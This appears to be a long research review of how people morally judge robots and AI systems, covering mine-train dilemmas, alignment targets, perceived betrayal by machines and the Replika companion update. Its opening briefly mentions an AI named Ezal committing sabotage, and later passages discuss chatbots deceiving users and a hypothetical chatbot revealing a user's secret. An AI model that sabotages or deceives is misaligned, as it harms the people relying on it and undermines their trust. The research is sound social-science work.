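The "double standard" in the title is that a single case changes people's minds more about AIs than about humans. Most people know far fewer AI systems than humans, so they infer more about other AIs from one case of sabotage than about other humans from one more dishonest office worker. Even after reading about the sabotage, participants expected less misconduct from AIs than from humans.

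Manoli and colleagues didn't ask whether the other AIs deserved blame for what Ezal did. Expecting an AI to behave badly is different from blaming it. For example, different chatbots may run on the same model, so a user who catches one deceiving her has some reason to be wary of another, but no reason to blame it for the first one's deception.

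## Whether people hold machines to the same moral norms as humans

Participants who expected AIs to misbehave after reading about Ezal were predicting behavior. A norm is a standard for what an agent may, should or must not do, regardless of what anyone expects. People can state a norm before anything has happened, but they blame an agent only afterwards, and blame also depends on the agent's intentions and ability to choose.

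People can therefore hold two agents to the same norm but blame one more than the other. A new nurse and an experienced one should both check the dose, but most of us would blame the new nurse less for forgetting on her first night. Similarly, someone who blames a robot more than a human for the same choice may still think both should have chosen differently.

### The runaway mine train

Most of the research on this question uses one story. A train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and steering and is about to hit a wall. An agent at a switch can send it onto a side rail, where it would slow down, saving the four but killing a miner who is working there in a headset. The agent is either a repairman or "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot".

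In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) were the first to compare the moral norms people apply to robots and humans, using two online experiments with 316 people. They reported that people expected a robot more strongly than a human to sacrifice one miner to save others, and blamed the robot more when it didn't.

The difference in norms has not held up well. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, reanalysed the first of the two experiments, which had 127 participants. They found that 73.5% had thought it permissible for the robot to switch the train, compared with 65.4% for the human, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). In later American replications, the norms for humans and robots were indistinguishable. Malle and colleagues published thirteen studies of the dilemma in 2025, which Chen and Xie (2026),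 in *The Alignment Target Problem*, summarise as showing that people hold humans and robots to similar norms but blame humans less than robots for doing nothing.

An experiment by Komatsu and colleagues with 1,134 people in Japan and the United States shows how judgments of what is permissible can differ from judgments of blame. In their version of the trolley problem, the agent can stop the train by opening a chute and dropping coal onto the tracks, but a worker will fall with the coal and die. Participants said whether this was permissible, learned what the agent had decided, and then rated how much blame it deserved on a slider from none to the most possible.

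| | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Americans who think opening the chute is permissible | 56.8% | 54.8% |
| Japanese who think opening the chute is permissible | 39.7% | 50.6% |
| Mean blame for opening it (both countries) | 41.2 | 42.4 |
| Mean blame for not opening it (both countries) | 14.3 | 23.7 |

The Americans applied the same norm to the human and the robot. The Japanese were more willing to let the robot act, and the interaction between country and agent was significant (p = 0.04). Komatsu and colleagues had predicted this difference. They argue that people in Japan tend to keep the same relationships for life, which makes it harder to accept that one person may sacrifice another, and that a robot has no such relationships. Their first experiment, which used the original switch, gives this explanation less support, because the Japanese participants favoured the robot by about 10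 percentage points and the Americans in the 2015 study by a similar margin, about 8.

In both countries, people blamed the robot and the human about equally for opening the chute, but they blamed the robot more than the human for leaving it shut. This difference was not significant among the Americans alone, but there was no evidence that the two countries differed on this.

### Why people excuse a human who does nothing

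Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to imagine and justify a human's decision than a robot's. A participant can picture herself at the switch, looking at the man in the headset and being unable to switch the train. She may still think the repairman should have switched it, but she understands why he didn't. She has more trouble imagining what would make a robot hesitate.

In *AI in the Sky*, a study of drone strikes, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz described a choice between launching a strike on a terrorist, which puts a child's life at risk, and cancelling it, which risks an attack. Participants again applied the same norms to humans and machines but assigned different blame. They blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed an autonomous drone or an AI about as much for one decision as for the other, according to *Low-rank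 human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*.

So people don't always blame a human less for holding back. They may excuse whichever choice they find easier to justify, which for a military pilot could be going ahead with the mission. But this explanation is flexible enough to have fitted the opposite result too. To test it, researchers would need to ask one group how easily they can imagine making each choice, then use the answers to predict how another group assigns blame.

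Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* offers a simpler principle, that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. This principle fits the chute result poorly. Four people die if the robot leaves the chute shut, and one dies if the robot opens it, so people who judged the robot by outcomes should have blamed it more for leaving the chute shut, but they blamed it much more for opening the chute.

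Excluding some answers may also have affected the pattern. Of the 703 people who read about a robot at the chute, 151 wrote that a robot can't be judged morally or that its designers were to blame, and Komatsu and colleagues left them out of the averages. If all 151 had given the robot no blame and were split evenly between the two decisions, including them would lower the robot's average blame to about 33 for opening the chute and 19 for leaving it shut. People would still treat the robot and the human differently, but mostly by blaming the robot *less* for acting. Such exclusions are less likely to distort comparisons of norms, because only 4.6% of people raised these objections when explaining what was permissible, compared with 18.2% when explaining blame.

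The robot's appearance also matters. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz added drawings to the mine story and found the usual pattern of blame for a mechanical-looking robot but not for a humanoid one, possibly because people find it easier to put themselves in the place of something with a face. They also note that the pattern can disappear when the story draws attention to the victim, as when it says the agent will "direct the train toward the single miner" rather than "switch" the train.

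### Using a person to stop the train

The death of the miner on the side rail is a side effect, since the four would be saved even if the side rail were empty. In another dilemma, Footbridge, the only way to stop a runaway trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. The plan works only if the trolley hits him, so the agent is using him as a means of saving the others.

In Chu and Liu's (2023) *Machines and humans in sacrificial moral dilemmas*, participants thought that humans and robots should do much the same when the death was a side effect. In Footbridge, where the death is the means of saving others, more of them thought a robot should act than thought a human should. Participants in a second study judged decisions already made, and rated as more moral whichever decision people had thought the agent should make.

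Many people believe it is wrong to use someone as a tool, even to save more lives. That belief alone can't explain why they would treat a robot differently from a human, since the man on the bridge is used as a tool whoever pushes him. They must apply the prohibition more strictly to humans. Perhaps participants hesitate to demand that a person overcome the horror of pushing someone to his death, and assume that a robot feels no such horror.

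Judgments of humans and robots may also simply have more room to differ in Footbridge. Chen and Xie report that Markus Kneer and Juri Viehoff made a related point in 2025, that the type of agent is unlikely to matter in standard dilemmas because most people already favour saving the larger number. The chute story partly tests this, because opinion about it was split almost evenly, although the worker's death is a side effect (the coal stops the train). The Americans still didn't distinguish between human and robot, so divided opinion doesn't seem to be enough to produce a difference. The Japanese did, so a difference doesn't seem to require using a person as a means.

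Footbridge also differs from the mine story in that the agent pushes the victim by hand. Researchers could separate the two factors by having the agent drop the man through a trapdoor with a remote control. They would also need to explain a conflicting result from Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023). In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, people judged an AI more harshly than a human in the trolley case and about the same in Footbridge.

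### When people want a machine to choose differently

A value fork occurs when people think a machine and a human should act differently in the same situation. Kneer and Viehoff looked for value forks in decisions about scarce resources, where the fairest choice may not do the most good. For example, a hospital might have one dose of a drug and two patients, one of whom would benefit slightly more. Giving that patient the dose does the most good, while drawing lots gives both an equal chance. Chen and Xie report that people were more likely to say an AI should choose fairness over the greatest total benefit than to say a human should.

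The 2015 mine experiments had suggested nearly the opposite, that people want machines to maximise the number of lives saved. Other research also suggests that people don't want this in general. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (Laakasuo, 2023) describes experiments about a rescue at sea after two drunk people have caused an accident. Participants disapproved when a rescue robot saved the pair instead of one innocent victim, but accepted either choice from a human lifeguard. *Innocence over utilitarianism* (2023) reports the same preference for saving the one innocent person in a web survey of about 19,000 people. The preference reversed when all the victims were equally innocent or equally at fault. People seem to want the robot to consider guilt before the number of lives saved.

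Laakasuo also reports that people accept a human's decision to medicate a patient by force but reject the same decision by a machine, even when the circumstances and consequences are the same. Yet they allow both a human nurse and a robot nurse to disobey an order that might violate the patient's autonomy. A general dislike of machines making decisions would not explain this pattern, since it should lead people to object to the disobedient robot too.

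If people apply one moral norm differently to machines and humans, we can infer little about whether they do the same with another norm. For example, someone designing a machine to distribute medicine can't rely on studies of runaway-train dilemmas.

### Mentioning the programmers

A repair robot's actions depend partly on how engineers built it, but the usual mine story leaves the engineers out. Chen and Xie tested whether mentioning them changes people's answers. In August 2025 they randomly assigned 1,002 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, sex and ethnicity, to one of four versions. In the first three, the agent at the switch was a repairman, a robot, or a robot that the company's engineers had programmed. The fourth also had a programmed robot, but asked participants whether it was permissible for the engineers to program it to divert the train, and whether they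 should.

| Whom participants judged | Diverting the train is permissible | The train should be diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot described as programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers programming the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

When a brief mention of the robot's programming was included, the share of participants who said the robot should divert the train was 10.4 percentage points lower than when it was left out (p = 0.008). The share who said the engineers should divert the train was 13.4 points lower than the share for the robot whose programming was not mentioned (p = 0.001). Chen and Xie preregistered both comparisons. Participants' knowledge of AI made no detectable difference.

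Asking whether it is permissible to divert the train and asking whether it should be diverted measure different norms. Of the 333 people who thought it impermissible to divert the train, 89 still said that it should be diverted. Chen and Xie suggest that in a tragic case people may feel a duty to save the four without feeling that this makes it permissible to kill the fifth. Some participants may also have taken "permissible" to mean allowed by the rules of the mine.

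The equal figures of 71.1% for the repairman and the robot are limited evidence that people apply the same norm to both, because each group had only about 250 people. The true figures could differ by up to about 8 points in either direction. For the "should" question, the robot's true figure could be anywhere from about 2 points below the repairman's to 13 points above it. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a value fork about as large as the effect of mentioning the programmers.

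Chen and Xie consider two explanations for that effect. One is that engineers who program a robot turn a single terrible choice into a rule for every future case, and people may accept the choice but not the rule. The other is that people object to letting a machine make such decisions. Participants had explained their answers in a sentence or two, and Chen and Xie used a language model to sort these explanations by theme. The objection that a robot shouldn't make life-and-death decisions was the main theme for 7.6% of those who read about the plain robot and 12.4% of those who read about the programmed one. It was the main theme for only 5.6% of those who judged the engineers, although they approved of diverting the train about as rarely as those two groups. So this objection is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

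Another version of the story could test whether people are troubled by standing rules. In it, the mining company would write a rule telling its human repairmen to divert trains in such cases. If standing rules are the problem, people should approve less of a repairman who follows this one and of the managers who wrote it. If approval fell only for robots, the explanation would have to involve machines.

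### Three possible targets for alignment

Chen and Xie use these results to ask which norms an AI system should follow. They distinguish three targets:

- The human target is how a human should act in the situation.
- The machine target is how an AI system should act in the same situation.
- The designer target is how people should program an AI system to act in it.

A developer who uses the human target would have the robot do whatever a good repairman would do. This standard is familiar, but a robot may see more, calculate faster and feel no panic, and these differences could matter morally. The machine target allows for these differences, but someone has to work out the special norms for machines. The designer target starts from the position of engineers, who have months to think and decide for many cases at once.

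The survey provides only weak evidence that ordinary people treat the designer as a separate target, though the distinction is useful whatever the survey shows. Approval was lower for the engineers than for the repairman, by 8.2 points on permissibility (p = 0.050) and 7.8 points on the "should" question (p = 0.058), both borderline results. The engineers and the programmed robot were only 1 and 3 points apart, far too little to be significant in groups of this size. The clearest difference is between two descriptions of a robot, one of which mentions its programming, and both belong to the machine target.

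People judge a robot differently when reminded that it has makers, which complicates any attempt to design robots to do what people want from a robot. Chen and Xie warn that a robot may do what people want from a robot and still seem wrong to them once they learn that someone programmed it to do so. The answers of people who have had the reminder may be a better guide, since every real robot has makers. But the story participants read doesn't say whether the engineers wrote an explicit rule or trained the robot on examples, and participants might judge a trained system, such as a chatbot, less strictly.

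### From how people judge to how to build

Such surveys provide evidence that people think a machine should act differently from a human in some situations. This is a reason for engineers to build machines that act differently only if machines should do what people think they should do, and the surveys provide no evidence for that assumption.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) challenges the second step with David Hume's argument that facts about what people do or prefer can't by themselves entail what anyone ought to do. This is correct, but a defender of the surveys can state the missing "ought" explicitly. If she believes the public should have a say in how rescue robots behave, she needs to know what the public thinks. Komatsu and colleagues have a more practical reason for asking, which is that people won't trust or accept robots whose decisions they find wrong. Neither reason makes the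 majority right, so if most people wanted a rescue robot to save their own countrymen first, its engineers could still refuse.

People also disagree with each other. A third of Chen and Xie's participants thought that diverting the train was impermissible. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, argue that when people reasonably disagree, collecting values from the public doesn't sufficiently justify a system's controversial choices or make them politically legitimate. Somebody still has to decide, because a robot with no instructions will let the train hit the wall, and that is a choice too. But the need for a decision is no reason to make it by survey instead of, say, by legislation.

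Even a designer who always followed the majority would rarely need to build the robot differently. Most people in all four of Chen and Xie's groups favoured diverting the train, so she would build the same robot whichever of the three targets she chose. The differences between groups would change her design only where opinion is almost evenly split, as it was in Japan about the chute.

Differences in blame between robots and humans are an even poorer guide to how robots should behave. In the chute story, people blamed the robot more for opening the chute than for leaving it shut. A company that wanted to avoid blame would therefore build a robot that left it shut, although 52.4% of participants thought it permissible for the robot to open it. But because people blame a robot more than a human for doing nothing, a manufacturer might conclude that its robots should be readier to act.

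Some of these judgements seem to depend on things that shouldn't matter, such as whether the robot in the drawing has a humanlike body. A defender of separate norms can answer that other differences between humans and machines do matter. The same software may face the choice in a thousand mines, and a robot won't have to live with the memory of killing someone. To find out which kind of difference explains a value fork, researchers could show the same people the human and robot versions side by side and ask whether they stand by their different answers. If they don't, engineers have little reason to build a separate norm into a machine.

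Finally, asking what a machine should decide assumes that it should be deciding. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies which found that people dislike having machines make moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decisions turn out well. Chen and Xie's participants answered yes-or-no questions, so they could say that the robot shouldn't be at the switch only in their written comments. There may be no time to call a human about a runaway train, but a hospital choosing between two patients often has time to let the machine advise and a doctor decide. Bigman and Gray examined this arrangement as a way to make such machines more acceptable.

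## What betrayal is and whether a machine can be felt to commit it

Only a party the victim trusted can commit betrayal, whereas people can condemn a robot for breaking a moral norm without ever having relied on it. Elangovan and Shapiro (1998) gave a standard definition of betrayal as a "voluntary violation of mutually known pivotal expectations" by a trusted party, which could threaten the well-being of the person who trusted. Lalot, Bertram and colleagues (2026) start from this definition in *The Things We Do to Each Other*, a study of 1,131 people who described a time they had betrayed someone.

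The definition has four conditions: a relationship of trust, expectations that both parties know about, a voluntary violation of those expectations, and possible harm. Machines meet some of these conditions more easily than others.

### The conditions one by one

The first condition for betrayal is a relationship of trust. Lalot and colleagues describe it as one between people, which would rule out chatbots. But some users behave as if they had a relationship with one. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, one participant talked to hers about the pain of possibly losing her boyfriend, and said she was sad to be telling an AI because she had nobody else to turn to. Another participant, who felt that the chatbot wasn't listening, was "completely heartbroken".

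A closer relationship with a machine doesn't always lead people to blame it when it fails. *Falling out with AI-buddies* reports four studies of AI assistants that failed to provide a service. People who saw the assistant as a partner were more inclined to blame themselves than people who saw it as a servant, but they were also less willing to use it again.

The expectations have to be pivotal, meaning central to the relationship, and both parties have to know about them. A chatbot can write that it will keep a secret, but whether it knows what the user expects is as open to dispute as whether Jarvis knew about the groundwater. Users may not have the expectation either. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) presented people with a scenario meant to depict betrayal, in which an AI reveals, after many years, that it has been using a person's information to improve itself and increase profit.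 Fifteen respondents (54%) had mixed feelings about it, six thought it was good and six thought it was bad. Some said the user should have known better, and nobody described it as disloyal.

The third condition, that the violation is voluntary, is the hardest for a machine to meet. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance* (2025) argues that betrayal always involves self-interest and an intention to harm, so a robot can disappoint people but cannot, strictly speaking, betray them. Requiring an intention to harm is too strict. A man who has an affair usually hopes his wife will never find out, but he still betrays her. Lalot and colleagues describe the psychologist Chan's distinction between incidental and intentional betrayal, which allows for such cases. In an incidental betrayal, someone pursues his own goal and harms the victim as collateral damage, much as the chairman harms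 the environment. In an intentional betrayal, the harm is the main aim. A robot with no wish to hurt its owner could still commit an incidental betrayal, provided it has goals and can choose how to pursue them.

Some researchers drop the third condition and count accidental betrayals, in which the betrayer neither intended nor foresaw the result. Lalot and colleagues also include unintentional violations in their definition, so whether an event counts as betrayal depends on how someone perceives it. This suits a study of people's memories. But if perceiving a betrayal is enough, a user who feels betrayed by her chatbot cannot be mistaken. A woman who believes her sister sold her letters feels betrayed even if a burglar took them, but most of us would say her sister hasn't betrayed her.

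The definition requires only that harm be possible. A man who reads a friend's diary has betrayed her even if he tells nobody and she never finds out.

People ordinarily use the word "betrayal" more loosely than this. In an earlier study by Lalot, the betrayal people most often recalled suffering was infidelity, but they also described lies, gossip, revealed secrets, friends who cut ties without warning, and many disappointed hopes. The instructions in the 2026 study told participants that to betray can mean "to disappoint the hopes or expectations of another". Unless researchers find a way to separate betrayal from disappointment, a participant who says that a machine betrayed her may mean only that it disappointed her.

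### Trusting and merely relying

Philosophers separate betrayal from disappointment by distinguishing trust from reliance. Annette Baier drew this contrast in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), where she wrote that trust "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, disappointment is for Baier the right response when we merely relied on someone. An employer who films her cashiers all day relies on them not to steal, but she doesn't trust them. If one of them steals anyway, he disappoints her without betraying her trust.

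Baier's sentence distinguishes between being betrayed, let down and disappointed, and *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* criticizes most later philosophers for ignoring the second. Someone who forgets to water a friend's plants lets the friend down, but few people would call it a betrayal. A questionnaire that offers only "betrayed" and "disappointed" would lead respondents to misclassify such cases.

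Richard Holton describes trust as a particular way of relying on someone, an account that *Data over dialogue* (2025) applies to medical AI. Someone who trusts another person is ready to feel betrayed if he fails her and grateful if he doesn't. She treats him as a person she could resent, whereas a tool would only annoy her. By this test many users do trust their chatbots, since they are ready to feel betrayed, but philosophers disagree about whether they are right to. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) reports the view that trusting an artefact is a category mistake, because genuine trust is possible only between persons. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Karen Jones held in a 1996 paper that we can trust anything that has a will, and only such things. She included firms and governments, and allowed that an agent might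 be "natural or artificial".

### A brake, an adviser and a secret

A driver whose brake fails on a hill may swear at the car, but it hasn't betrayed her, even though she relied on it. Katherine Hawley makes the same point about a shelf that collapses under a vase. If the car's manufacturer knew about the defect and kept quiet, the driver can reasonably feel betrayed by the company, which had a choice and knew what she expected.

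A financial adviser tells a client that a fund is safe, although he doubts it, because he earns a commission on every sale. This meets all four conditions, even if the fund does well. In that case he has betrayed the client without disappointing her, so betrayal isn't just a severe form of disappointment. Most people were willing to say that Ken the robot receptionist lied, so they might also say that software betrayed the client if it recommended the same fund for the same commission. But the commission goes to the company that sells the software, so the company is the more obvious traitor.

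A chatbot entrusted with a secret is a harder case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust* quotes a model of trust that Baier proposed, "A trusts B with valued item C". Suppose a user tells her chatbot she is pregnant, and her sister finds out. If a software fault showed the conversation to the wrong account, the chatbot is like the brake. If the company sold the conversation to an advertiser, the company betrayed her. But suppose the sister was using the same chatbot to plan a holiday, and it mentioned the pregnancy because that made for a better plan. This looks like an incidental betrayal by the chatbot itself, if a chatbot can have goals and know what a secret is.

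It also matters whom the user thought she was trusting. The Oxford Internet Institute describes interviews in which researchers found that users of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa thought of it as having an identity separate from Amazon's. When they worried about their data, they blamed Amazon and other technology companies rather than Alexa. People can evidently see a machine as distinct from the company behind it and still hold that company responsible for what the machine does.

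### What people will pay to avoid betrayal

Economists study betrayal by observing people's choices rather than asking about their feelings. In a trust game, a participant can let another player decide whether to share the winnings or keep them. In a matching version of the game, chance decides. Participants demand better odds to trust a person than to gamble on chance, even when the possible payments are the same. Bohnet and Zeckhauser took this as evidence of betrayal aversion, a dislike of betrayal beyond the dislike of losing money. *What you don't know won't hurt you* isolates this aversion by holding the probability of betrayal fixed and varying whether participants might find out that somebody had betrayed them. Participants invested about a third less when they might find out.

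Put roughly, a betrayal-averse investor judges an adviser like this:

value of using the adviser = expected return − cost of risk − (chance of betrayal × emotional cost of betrayal).

Suppose an adviser would earn a client a dollar more than she could earn alone, at no extra risk, but there is a 5% chance that he will betray her, which would hurt as much as losing $30. The risk of betrayal is then as bad for her as losing $1.50 (5% of $30). That outweighs the extra dollar, so she will turn him down even though he would make her richer.

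Products seem to provoke something similar. Koehler and Gershoff asked people in 2003 to choose between two airbags. With the first, a driver in a serious accident had a 2% chance of dying. With the second, she had a 1% chance of dying, plus a 0.01% chance that the airbag itself would kill her. The second is almost twice as safe, but only 32.6% chose it. Koehler and Gershoff called this betrayal aversion, although on Baier's account nobody can trust an airbag. The choice doesn't show that participants would feel betrayed, because they may have found it worse for a safety device to cause a death than to fail to prevent one, or they may have misjudged how small 0.01% is.

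Kormylo, Adjerid and colleagues (2025), in *Till Tech Do Us Part*, tested for betrayal aversion towards algorithms. An earlier version of the paper, in Kormylo's dissertation *A Jagged Little Pill* (2023), describes the experiment in detail. The 275 participants, recruited online, played an investment game that paid them according to their results. In each round, they chose whether to invest for themselves or let an adviser do it. Some had an algorithm as their adviser, while others had Brandon, a professionally dressed business student they met on a video call, who passed on the same algorithm's recommendations.

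After ten rounds, a third of the participants read that the adviser would sometimes deliberately over-invest, because it earned money by investing often. Another third read that it sometimes made accidental errors, and the rest read no warning. The table shows how often participants then used the adviser, and how far they agreed afterwards, from 1 to 5, that they would feel betrayed if the adviser's investment lost money. (The ratings are calculated from Kormylo's regression coefficients.)

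| | No warning | Warning of errors | Warning of self-interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which people used the human | 45.1% | 45.2% | 29.1% |
| Rounds in which people used the algorithm | 40.6% | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Would feel betrayed by the human | 2.74 | 2.95 | 3.55 |
| Would feel betrayed by the algorithm | 3.13 | 3.16 | 2.85 |

The warning of self-interest cut use of the human adviser by 16 percentage points, while the warning of errors made no difference. Neither warning reduced use of the algorithm. Kormylo tested the interaction and found that the warning of self-interest affected use of the two advisers differently (p = 0.031). The evidence was weaker with controls for gender, education, employment and experience with investing and algorithms (p of about 0.08). A second experiment, with 123 students and a different human adviser, showed a similar interaction (p = 0.026).

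This experiment is useful because it compares the two warnings. An adviser who makes mistakes can disappoint an investor as badly as one who serves himself, so people who feared only disappointment should have avoided both. But participants may also have suspected that an adviser with a motive to over-invest would do it more often than the warning implied, and avoided him to protect their money. That suspicion would be sensible and unrelated to hurt feelings.

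For the algorithm, the figures make a drop of more than about 8 points unlikely. Kormylo suggests that there was some betrayal aversion towards it early on, but the estimated drop over the first ten rounds after the warning was less than one point. People might still be able to feel betrayed by a machine. Participants met Brandon face to face and had no comparable contact with the algorithm, so, as Kormylo also suggests, the relationship may have mattered more than whether the adviser was human. A chatbot that had talked to participants for a week might have had a larger drop than the algorithm did.

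The question about feeling betrayed separates the two feelings less well than the choices do, because it is about a negative return, which could be due to bad luck in the market. Even people who had read no warning about the algorithm answered slightly above the midpoint on average, so some of them were probably using "betrayed" to mean "let down".

Avoiding the human adviser cost participants about $2.15 each, a fifth of what they would otherwise have earned, though this estimate was only borderline significant (p = 0.072). The loss came from turning down good advice and would have been the same whatever their reason.

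### When a virtual assistant betrays a customer

Saenger, Kuchmaner and Bateman (2024) found in *Betrayed by AI* that people can feel betrayed by software. Their three studies examined virtual assistants such as Alexa. A betrayal by the assistant caused users psychological discomfort, which strengthened their sense of betrayal and made them feel less close to the assistant. They also became less willing to buy products it later recommended.

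In this account, a person feels bad first, and the feeling strengthens her conclusion that the assistant betrayed her. This order is surprising because we might expect the conclusion to cause the feeling. If the account is right, some users may be using the word "betrayal" to make sense of an unpleasant feeling that an ordinary failure could also produce.

Perceived betrayal is the only measure that comes close to separating betrayal from disappointment. A customer whose assistant ordered the wrong shoes three times might feel uncomfortable, cool towards it and ignore its next suggestion without feeling betrayed. To learn whether betrayal has effects beyond those of disappointment, researchers would need to compare an assistant that misleads a customer for profit with one that costs her just as much by mistake.

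These results are compatible with Kormylo's. Saenger and colleagues studied assistants that people had formed relationships with, while the investors had dealt with their algorithm for only a few minutes. People may also be more willing to say that a machine has betrayed them than to give up money to avoid it.

### Error or deliberate choice

Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, directly compared a mistake with a decision. They had 44 students carry out two military scouting missions in a computer game, following a partner who could detect explosives. Half the students had a human soldier as their partner, and half had a four-legged robot. On each mission an explosion went off a few metres ahead, harming nobody. The partner then explained either that its sensor had been too weak or that it had chosen the quickest route despite the danger because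 they were losing time.

The students rated the partner's ability, integrity and benevolence, meaning concern for their interests. On a scale from 1 to 5, the benevolence rating fell from about 4 to just over 3 after the explosion. It rose to 3.8 when the partner blamed the sensor, but fell further, to 2.7, when the partner said it had made a choice. Ability ratings recovered somewhat after both explanations. The students evidently cared whether the partner had put them in danger on purpose, which is what separates betrayal from an accident.

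But nobody asked the students whether they felt betrayed, and doubting a partner's benevolence is not the same as feeling betrayed by it. A driver who learns that her navigation app always picks the fastest road, however dangerous, will stop believing that it looks after her interests, but she may not think it has betrayed her. The partner also may not have violated a known expectation, since the students' orders were to search the area as quickly as possible. The apologetic wording of the error explanation ("I failed to advise you correctly") may also have helped.

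The students rated the human and the robot about equally (p = 0.884 for the average difference). But with 22 people in each group, the study was likely to detect a difference only if it was very large, roughly 0.85 standard deviations or more. Both partners were characters in a game, and the students found even the human soldier only moderately humanlike (2.7 out of 5, compared with 2.2 for the robot).

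### An expressive robot makes mistakes

Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, looked for physical signs of a social reaction. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a humanoid robot that a hidden operator controlled from a script. Pepper said the same things to all of them, but it made eye contact, gestured and nodded with half of the men and stayed still with the rest.

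The men chatted with Pepper, chose items for survival on a desert island and ranked paintings, and Pepper tried to change their minds. In the first two rounds it behaved well. In the third it interrupted them, made irrelevant remarks and defended its choices with bad logic. The researchers measured activity at the front of the brain with a forehead sensor, the hormone oxytocin in saliva, trust with a questionnaire, and how often the men took Pepper's advice.

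*Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) concludes that people treat an expressive robot's mistake as a social violation and a motionless robot's mistake as a malfunction. After mistakes, trust in both versions of the robot fell, and the robot's influence on the male participants' choices dropped by more than half. The expressive robot's mistakes also brought more activity in brain regions that people use to notice broken norms and to work out what others intend. Higher oxytocin went with lower trust, although oxytocin is better known for its role in bonding.

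Topoglu and colleagues write of norm violations and vigilance. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* goes further and compares the men's experience to "a social betrayal". The evidence supports the more cautious wording. The same brain regions could become active when someone is confused or embarrassed. Interrupting a person is also rude rather than treacherous, and Pepper had made no promise and kept no secret.

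Oxytocin can't show whether someone feels betrayed either, because its relationship to trust differs between experiments. It is associated with less trust in one experiment, but in a study from August 2026 described by the University of Zurich, it increased trust among men who were not very trusting to begin with. The researchers don't yet know why.

The link from brain activity through oxytocin to lost trust also comes from exploratory analyses. It appeared only in the expressive group, but each group had only about 25 men, so the link may not really differ between them. All the participants were young men, as Ayaz and colleagues point out, and they met only one kind of robot.

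Pepper would suit a more direct test. Participants could tell it something private during the friendly rounds and later hear it repeat this to a stranger, either because of a fault or to win the stranger over. A human actor could do the same with other participants. The researchers could then ask everyone to choose between "betrayed", "let down" and "disappointed", and to say whether it was Pepper, its operator or the company that built it that had done this to them.

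## Users who felt betrayed when companion chatbots changed

The men who met Pepper had known the robot for less than three hours when it started to misbehave, but Travis Butterworth of Denver had spent three years with Lily Rose, a character he had designed on the companion chatbot Replika. The app listed them as married. In early February 2023, she began to turn down his advances. "Lily Rose is a shell of her former self," he told Reuters. Tong's Reuters story from that March, *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, describes how he and other users grieved.

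### What happened at Replika

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that the app let minors see sexually inappropriate content. It gave Replika's developer, Luka, 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. Luka removed erotic role play for users in every country, without telling them. Chatbots that had flirted and sexted now replied "let's change the subject". Some users wrote on Reddit that they were in crisis, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let users go back to the original version of their companion, but only if they had signed up before 1 February.

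De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, describe the removal as a response to the Italian order. Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, told Reuters that it had nothing to do with the order and that she had wanted to set safety and ethical standards. The disagreement matters because betrayal has to be voluntary. Luka would have some excuse if a regulator had forced it to act, but on Kuyda's account the company chose freely.

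Betrayal also requires an expectation that both sides know about. Kuyda said Replika had never promised adult content. Its former head of AI, Artem Rodichev, said sexting and role play were part of the business model, which Kuyda disputed. Luka had briefly advertised "NSFW" (not suitable for work) pictures, and it charged $69.99 a year for features that included making the chatbot a romantic partner. Subscribers could reasonably think that Luka knew what they expected, whatever it had promised.

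### What users posted

De Freitas and colleagues compared Reddit posts from before and after the change. They collected 12,793 posts written by 3,784 users in January and February 2023, from every forum with "replika" in its name. They used one language model to classify the posts as positive, negative or neutral, and another to detect emotions such as anger, sadness and joy.

The number of posts rose from 93 to 374 a day. Negative posts rose from 23 to 141 a day, or from about 25% to 38% of all posts. Their share didn't rise in the same weeks of 2022, or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the increase was probably a reaction to what happened that February. Posts containing the word "refund" went from 3 to 321. Posts with phrases that suggest mental health problems, such as "I feel alone", went from 4 to 63, still less than 1% of the posts after the change.

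Two of the researchers checked 100 posts that the model had labelled as sad. Only 65 explicitly expressed sadness, but 60 of those attributed it to a change in the user's Replika, and 40 linked it to losing the Replika completely. The model's labels are therefore unreliable for single posts, though its main finding still holds. Posts labelled as joyful had also increased, and these were mostly jokes, irony, tricks for getting round the filter and fond memories of the old Replika.

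The researchers' dividing line, 3 February, was also the date of the Italian order, so some of the early posts may be complaints about the regulator. The sample is also weak evidence of how common distress was, because the 3,784 people who posted make up about 0.2% of the 2 million users Replika said it had, and people with a grievance are more likely to post.

### Whether it is still the same companion

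De Freitas and colleagues think users reacted so strongly because they believed they had lost their original companion, a belief the researchers call identity discontinuity. Earlier research found that people judge whether someone is still the same person more by moral character and personality than by memory, including when they judge a relative with a neurodegenerative disease. A companion that suddenly turns cold might therefore seem like somebody else, even if it remembers every conversation.

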